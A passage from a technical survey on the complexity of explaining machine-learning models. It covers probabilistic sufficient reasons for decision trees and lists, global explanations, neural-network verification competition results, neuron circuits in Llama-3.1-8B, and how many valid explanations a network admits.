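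The proof first shows that it is hard to tell whether fixing some features at 1 can make a tree output 1 almost always or only rarely. It then adds a large block of new features and makes the tree also output 1 when the whole block is 1. If fixing some of the original features at 1 makes the original tree output 1 almost always, those features form a small reason for the all-ones input. Otherwise, any reason must fix nearly the whole block.

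The theorem assumes that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem in quasi-polynomial time, such as $2^{(\log n)^2}$. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

For perceptrons, by contrast, choosing the features is easy when the open features are fair coin flips, because ranking features by importance still works. Finding how many to include is hard because it requires comparing a probability with $\delta$, and computing that probability exactly is a #P-hard counting problem. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the exact computation by letting the threshold vary slightly. Their algorithm picks a random threshold between $\delta-\varepsilon$ and $\delta+\varepsilon$, estimates probabilities by sampling, and finds the number of features by binary search. A random threshold is unlikely to fall so close to one of the true probabilities that sampling cannot tell which is larger. With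 high probability, the result is a smallest reason for the chosen threshold, and the running time is polynomial in the number of features and $1/\varepsilon$.

### Trees whose parts share few features

Arenas and colleagues also identify a property that makes both problems tractable for trees. Each node has a count of the features that appear both in the subtree rooted at that node and elsewhere in the tree, and the split number is the largest of these counts. It is 0 for the lender's tree, which tests each feature once. The tree that outputs 0 when exactly two features are 1 has split number 2, because both subtrees below the root test the same two features.

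If the split number is at most a constant $c$, a smallest $\delta$-sufficient reason can be found in polynomial time. The algorithm works up from the leaves. For each node and each size $s$, it computes the highest probability of the desired output that at most $s$ fixed features can achieve in the subtree. If the node's own feature is fixed, only the branch that $x$ follows counts. If it is open, the algorithm averages the two branches and tries every way of dividing the remaining features between them. For the applicant $(1,1,1)$, it gives:

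| Node | No features fixed | One fixed | Two fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ (root) | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1 |

The root's entry for one feature is 3/4, which comes from fixing income and taking the value of the node below. Fixing a feature lower down instead gives the average of 0 and 1, which is 1/2. So one feature is enough for $\delta=3/4$, but $\delta=0.9$ requires two.

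When subtrees share features, their choices of which shared features to fix must agree, so the algorithm keeps a separate entry for each subset of the shared features that might be fixed, at most $2^c$ per node. Combining two branches requires comparing at most $4^c$ pairs of subsets. The exponent of the tree's size does not depend on $c$, so the problem is FPT in the split number.

### Few leaves or few rules

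The search for exact reasons is FPT in the number $m$ of leaves with the less common label, or in the number of rules. The logical theorem behind that result cannot be used to count completions. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) replaces it with an algorithm that can count them. The paper states FPT results for decision trees in $m$ and for decision lists and sets in the number of terms. These results cover local reasons and global patterns of feature values, with either a required probability or a limit on the number of exceptions.

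The first step is to write the number of completions with a given output as a short sum. In the decision set from earlier, the terms "$x=1$ and $y=1$" and "$y=0$ and $z=1$" give output 0 and the default output is 1, so the input $(0,0,1)$ has output 0. If only $z=1$ is fixed, the first term matches one completion, the second matches two, and none matches both. The number of completions with output 0 is $1+2-0=3$ out of 4, so $\{z\}$ is a 3/4-sufficient reason, with one feature fewer than the smallest exact sufficient reason. In general, inclusion–exclusion gives a sum over at most $2^m$ combinations of $m$ terms. For a tree, one count per leaf is enough because no input reaches two leaves.

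The second step groups features into types. Two features have the same type if they appear in the same terms with the same required values. With $m$ terms there are at most $3^m$ types, because each term can require 1, require 0 or leave the feature out. Features of the same type with the same value in $x$ are interchangeable, so it matters only how many of them the reason contains.

The third step limits these numbers. Suppose a reason fixes some but not all features of two types, $A$ and $B$, without contradicting any term. Replacing a fixed feature of type $B$ with one of type $A$ doubles the counts for terms that contain $A$ but not $B$, and halves those for terms that contain $B$ but not $A$. If both groups add to the total, replacing features in at least one of the two directions never lowers it. The algorithm can repeat these replacements until one type is completely fixed or completely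 open. It therefore tries only reasons in which every type but one is completely fixed, is completely open, or has a single fixed feature that contradicts a term. For the remaining type, it computes the smallest sufficient number directly.

The proof overlooks the case where both groups subtract from the total. This does no harm for trees and sets, because a smallest reason then fixes only features that block a leaf or a term. It does matter for lists such as this one:

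1. If $a_1,\dots,a_4$ and $b_1,\dots,b_4$ are all 1, output 1.
2. Otherwise, if $a_1,\dots,a_4$ and $k_1,\dots,k_4$ are all 1, output 0.
3. Otherwise, if $b_1,\dots,b_4$ and $k_1,\dots,k_4$ are all 1, output 0.
4. Otherwise, if $h=1$, output 1.
5. Otherwise, output 0.

On the input with $h=0$ and every other feature 1, fixing two of the $a$ features and two of the $b$ features gives a probability of about 0.5195. Fixing four features in any other combination of types gives at most 0.5156. For $\delta=0.518$, the smallest reason therefore has four features, but the algorithm never tries this combination and returns a reason with five. Trying every possible number of fixed features per type still gives an XP algorithm for lists, but the FPT result needs a further argument.

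The running time includes a factor of $4^{3^m}$, which is 262,144 for $m=2$ and about $1.8\times10^{16}$ for $m=3$. The factor is smaller when fewer types occur. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider ask whether single-exponential time is possible.

As with exact reasons, limiting only the size of the reason puts the problem in XP for trees, though it remains W[2]-hard, and does not make it tractable for lists or sets.

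### One decision or all decisions

The search becomes easier if the explanation has to be right on average over all inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz define a global $\delta$-sufficient reason as a set of features without fixed values. We draw a random input $x$, keep its values on the set, and redraw the other features. The output must stay the same with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over $x$. For the tree that outputs 0 when exactly two of three features are 1, the probabilities are:

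| Number of features fixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, for $(1,1,1)$ | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Global | 0.531 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 1 |

As more features are fixed, the local probability falls and then rises, while the global one only rises. Fixing a feature can make the output less predictable for some inputs, but Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that it never does so on average, whatever the model or input distribution.

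Greedy deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal global reason whenever the global probability can be computed. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If the distribution comes from a finite dataset, it also takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The local version is still NP-hard in that setting for neural networks and for models that combine several decision trees.

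Monotonicity alone does not give a reason close to the smallest size. Whether we get one depends on how much each new feature contributes. In the global row, the gains are about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.38, so each feature adds more than the one before. A function is supermodular if a feature always adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets, and submodular if it adds at most as much. With independent features, the global probability for sufficient reasons is supermodular. For contrastive explanations, where we redraw the features in the set and want the output to change, the global probability is submodular.

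Submodularity suits an algorithm that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the most useful one, because features that look useless at first never become important later. For global contrastive explanations over a dataset $D$ with independent features, this algorithm finds an explanation within a factor of order $\ln|D|$ of the smallest size. The bound for sufficient reasons has an extra term that grows with how much a feature's contribution can increase as others are added. The local versions have neither property, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee explanations within any bounded factor of the smallest size for them, even when the dataset contains a single example.

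Parity is the worst case for adding features one at a time. If the output depends on whether an odd number of certain features are 1, no feature helps until all the others are in the set. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, handle such cases with Fourier analysis. With outputs written as $-1$ and $1$, and $f_K(x)$ the average output when the features in $K$ are known, the global probability for independent features is

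$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+\mathbb{E}[f_K(x)^2]\bigr).$$

The model can be written as a weighted sum of basis functions, each depending on a particular set of features. The expectation in the formula is the sum of the squared weights of the functions that use only features in $K$. All the squared weights add up to 1, so only a few can be large. The algorithm finds the large ones by querying the model and discards features that contribute little to them. At most $63k^2/(8\varepsilon)$ features remain, however many the model has. The algorithm then tries every set of at most $k$ of these.

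With high probability, the algorithm's result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable global probability. The algorithm is FPT in $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of values per feature, even for a black-box model. Finding a smallest local reason, however, is W[2]-hard in $k$ even for monotone neural networks.

Adding features greedily found the best set in 7 of 120 runs on parities of two or more hidden features, while the Fourier method always found it. The difference was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real datasets. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of those 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the greedy set's probability was never more than 0.018 below the best.

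## Judging whether a tractability result is usable

Before relying on an FPT result, a user should check how fast $f(k)$ grows, whether $k$ is small in real models, and whether the theorem covers the architecture, the inputs and the query.

### How fast f(k) grows

The table gives the largest $k$ for which $f(k)$ is at most a billion, and the corresponding $k$ for a computer a thousand times faster.

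| $f(k)$ | Largest $k$ with $f(k)\le10^9$ | Largest $k$ with $f(k)\le10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2^k$ | 29 | 39 |
| $k^k$ | 9 | 11 |
| $2^{2^k}$ | 4 | 5 |
| $2^{2^{2^k}}$ | 2 | 2 |

Faster hardware helps when the running time grows as $2^k$, but hardly at all when it grows as a tower of exponentials. The logical meta-theorems for rank-width give running times with such towers, so they are mainly a reason to look for a direct algorithm. For decision trees with few leaves of one label, there is a direct algorithm whose running time has a factor of only $2^m$.

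A published bound can also be much looser than the algorithm it describes, like the one Adolfi and colleagues prove for the robustness of a small region.

The fixed exponent of $n$ matters too. Oum's algorithm for approximating rank-width takes about $8^k n^4$ steps. For a circuit with 1,000 gates and $k=5$, it would take about a year at a billion steps per second, and it produces only the decomposition that the main algorithm needs as input.

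### Parameter values in real models

Some circuits in language models are very small. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses repeatedly. They estimated each MLP neuron's effect on the next word across ten million prompts and kept the top five neurons per layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, divided the graph into groups, and tested the groups on new prompts by setting neurons to zero.

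One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, raises the probability of words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers kept these six, plus four that are important on many kinds of prompt, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. On 8,000 test prompts, the median KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the removal was 0.053, where 0 means identical predictions. Removing only the six neurons gave a median of 4.99.

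Most predictions have no known explanation of this kind. With groups limited to 128 neurons, only 10.3% of test prompts had a group that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. The figure was 3.3% for at least twelve layers.

Circuits for grammatical agreement can be larger. In the same model, Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject, and about 200 reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. These sizes are not directly comparable with those of Shilov and colleagues, who intervene only at the last position in a sentence and leave the other layers intact, whereas Arora, Wu and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two neurons. The choice of unit matters even more, since circuits made from the outputs of MLP layers were about 100 times larger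 than circuits made from neurons.

Other models have small values for some parameters and large ones for others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks ranging from aircraft controllers with five inputs to an image classifier with 150,528.

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons per layer, Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | Shilov and colleagues |
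| Neurons in 13 example groups, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 to 42 | Shilov and colleagues |
| Neurons for subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.1-8B | about 100 to 200 | Arora and colleagues |
| Inputs and average layer width, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 and 50 | Ladner and colleagues |
| Inputs and hidden neurons, sentence classifier | 30 and 128 | Ladner and colleagues |
| Average smallest reason, three neural additive models | 3.8 to 5.6 features | Bassan and colleagues |

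Even a small parameter may not make a bound useful. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, and the algorithm that lists their linear regions has a bound of $50^{30}$ steps, or about $10^{51}$. Yet when researchers first verified these networks, many checks finished in times ranging from seconds to days. The bound is based on the worst-case number of regions, but verifiers can rule out large parts of the input space without listing the regions there.

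### Whether the theorem covers the case

The theorem that SHAP values are FPT in the width and largest threshold of a binarized network does not directly apply to the competition's traffic-sign classifiers. Two of the three networks contain some real-valued weights, and the inputs are pixel values rather than yes-or-no features. Where a neuron's normalization step comes just before its yes-or-no output, a user can combine the two into a threshold, but has to do this separately from the theorem. The networks are also wide, because a filter counts as a separate neuron at every position in the image. A single 3×3 filter on a 30×30 image makes a layer 784 neurons wide.

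Guarantees for language models may cover only part of a system. In one of the competition's tasks, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence as input. Researchers generate rewordings of a sentence and verify the classifier on the smallest box containing all of them. A successful check covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

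The set of allowed inputs can change both the explanation and the difficulty of finding it. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied a decision tree that recognizes digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks were enough to determine the prediction, but 15 were needed when all $4^{16}$ combinations of values were allowed. For each of the four extra blocks, two inputs differ in that block, match on the other 14, and get different predictions.

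The larger set is easy to check because each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs. A set of blocks is insufficient exactly when two leaves with different labels have boxes that overlap on every block in the set. The larger set is also easy to choose. When all combinations are allowed, a feature is necessary if changing it alone can ever change the output, and the necessary features are sufficient together because changing the others one at a time never alters it.

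This argument fails if some combinations of feature values are excluded. Suppose the only possible inputs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and they have different outputs. Either feature alone then determines the output, so an algorithm has to choose between them. In larger problems, such choices can make the search hard.

### Worst-case hardness and trained networks

The hardness proofs use networks that encode graphs or formulas, and training may never produce anything like them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, such as many redundant circuits, but think the evidence so far is against this. They argue that experiments with existing methods suggest worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on the difficulty in practice.

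A worst-case result shows that some networks are hard to explain, but it gives no lower bound for any particular trained network. Existing methods may perform poorly because the problems are hard or because the methods could be improved. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to explain.

Verification experiments give more direct evidence. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make them provably robust. Kaulen then ran a leading verifier on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, to check whether any pixel change within a given bound could alter the classification.

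| Image set and largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 4.0% |

About 95% of the 60,000 checks finished. The two wide CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, but one had eleven times as many timeouts as the other, so training and the size of the input region greatly affect how many checks time out. The network with fewer timeouts was far less accurate. Networks trained in the ordinary way may be harder to verify than any of these.

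### What solvers and verifiers can handle

Hard queries can often be answered in practice, using SAT solvers for small circuits and neural network verifiers for sufficient reasons. In a 2026 competition among thirteen verifiers, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108.

The benchmark designers choose the networks and time limits, so 94% is not a success rate for arbitrary networks. Many of the problems are also easy, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46% of the problems. Verifiers' answers are not always reliable either. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers hope to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool claims that no counterexample exists.

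Transformers are still hard to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of two vision transformers, with two and three layers and at most 76,000 weights each. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads because larger models are too difficult for verifiers. The same two networks appeared in the previous competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Two other benchmarks include larger transformers, but these have only four or five inputs.

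An explanation usually needs many verifier calls. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and a greedy pass that tries to drop each of them makes one call for each. At 100 seconds per call, this takes three and a half days for one image, and the result is only subset-minimal. Finding a smallest reason is a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem in general, and verifiers do not solve such problems directly.

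### When heuristics are enough

Fast methods without guarantees can find useful circuits in large models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record the activity of a model's components during ordinary runs. They predict each component's activity from that of earlier components by linear regression, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The links with nonzero coefficients form the circuit. On 16 synthetic tasks with known circuits and one real task, the method was about as accurate as methods that intervene on the model, and much faster. The researchers applied it to models with up to nine billion weights.

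The regression finds components whose activity is related, but it does not test whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Users can test this by running the circuit on new examples. Arora and colleagues, for instance, chose neurons greedily using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 others.

A heuristic is often good enough to show that something exists, such as a circuit of 200 neurons that works on a test set. But showing that something does not exist, such as a smaller circuit that works or a set of three neurons that can switch off a behaviour, requires an exhaustive search or a proof.

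### From MLP neurons to transformers

Nearly all the theorems about circuits concern MLPs. The hardness results plausibly extend to transformers as a class, since transformers contain MLPs and their attention layers can be set to contribute nothing. But the MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU and multiply some values together, so the proofs would need adapting.

Whether an algorithm carries over to transformers such as Llama depends on how it uses the model. Trying every subset of a region and finding a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search only require running the model, so both work for transformers. The algorithms based on linear regions rely on ReLU, and the chain representation for SHAP values relies on weights of $+1$ and $-1$, so they don't work for Llama.

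Many researchers study learned features instead of neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features can be easier to interpret than neurons, but there are more of them to search. In the regression method, the computation needed to link the features at two locations grows with the square of the dictionary size, so a dictionary eight times as large requires 64 times as much computation for this step.

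The autoencoder also reproduces the layer's activity imperfectly, so a circuit made of features needs an extra component for the error. Without it, the circuit describes a slightly different model. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and accurate as those made of features, so this added complexity may be unnecessary.

### Many valid explanations

An explanation that is easy to compute may still be hard to understand. A quasi-minimal circuit may contain tens of thousands of neurons, and even a tiny circuit may have several interpretations.

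Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria for explaining a network's inner workings lead to a unique explanation. They trained MLPs small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways:

- **Starting from circuits.** They tested every circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. This is more than the 64 subsets of six hidden neurons because their circuits could also leave out individual connections. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate that matched its activity. There were 536 such interpretations per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.
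- **Starting from algorithms.** They took two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that tracked each formula's intermediate values. As a test, they replaced these values with values from another input and compared the effects on the formula and the network. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

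Having 85 perfect circuits makes the search easier. The XOR network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. A random choice gives a perfect circuit about once in 3,100 tries, compared with once in 262,144 if only one circuit worked.

However, each additional solution weakens the explanation. A researcher who finds one of these circuits and interprets a neuron as an OR gate has shown that this interpretation fits, but not that the network works this way. Two methods can also return different circuits without either being wrong. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

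Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Any circuit that predicts the network's behaviour may be enough to predict or control it. An auditor who wants to know which computation led to a decision needs stronger evidence, such as a demonstration that the parts outside the circuit play no role. Méloux and colleagues experimented on toy networks and leave open whether large language models are equally ambiguous. But Shilov and colleagues found redundancy in Llama too. Removing any one of the six neurons that respond to "an" had almost no effect, while removing several at once could change the prediction substantially.

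### A worked example: Llama-3.1-8B

Suppose an auditor wants to know which neurons make Llama-3.1-8B choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The auditor considers one prompt and the six layers that contain the known group, and leaves the rest of the model intact. The four neurons that are important on many kinds of prompt always stay. A circuit is sufficient if the most likely next word does not change. At 1,000 runs of the model per second, the theorems support these verdicts:

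| Query | Parameter and value | Result | Cost for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient circuit | Neurons in the six layers: 86,016 | FPT, but useless | about $2^{86{,}000}$ runs |
| Smallest sufficient circuit | Circuit size: 6 | XP, but far too slow | $6\times10^{26}$ runs |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | None | Polynomial | 17 runs |
| Robustness of the group | Region size: 6 | FPT and usable | 63 runs |
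| Robustness of the group on every prompt | Region size: 6 | coNP-hard for MLPs even at size 1 | no practical bound |

Limiting depth and weight size would not help find the smallest circuit, since the query is W[1]-hard for MLPs even when depth, weight size and circuit size are all parameters. An exact solver is also unrealistic, because the model has nearly 60 times as many weights as the image classifier VGG-16, one of the largest networks in the 2026 competition. The binary search is fast, but it may return a circuit with thousands of unnecessary neurons. It also requires that removing all the removable neurons changes the prediction, which the auditor has to check first.

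The robustness query is the most useful of these. It shows exactly how many of the group's neurons can be removed without changing the prediction, and running it on all 8,000 test prompts would take less than nine minutes. For the 42-neuron group that Shilov and colleagues found for multiplication, trying all subsets would take about 140 years per prompt, but checking every set of up to three missing neurons would take 12 seconds.

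The auditor can also narrow down the size of the smallest circuit. If the known group is sufficient on the chosen prompt, the smallest circuit has at most six neurons besides the four that always stay. Testing every single neuron takes 86 seconds, and testing every pair takes 43 days. If no single neuron or pair is sufficient, the smallest circuit has between three and six neurons besides those four. Testing every set of three would take about 3,400 years.
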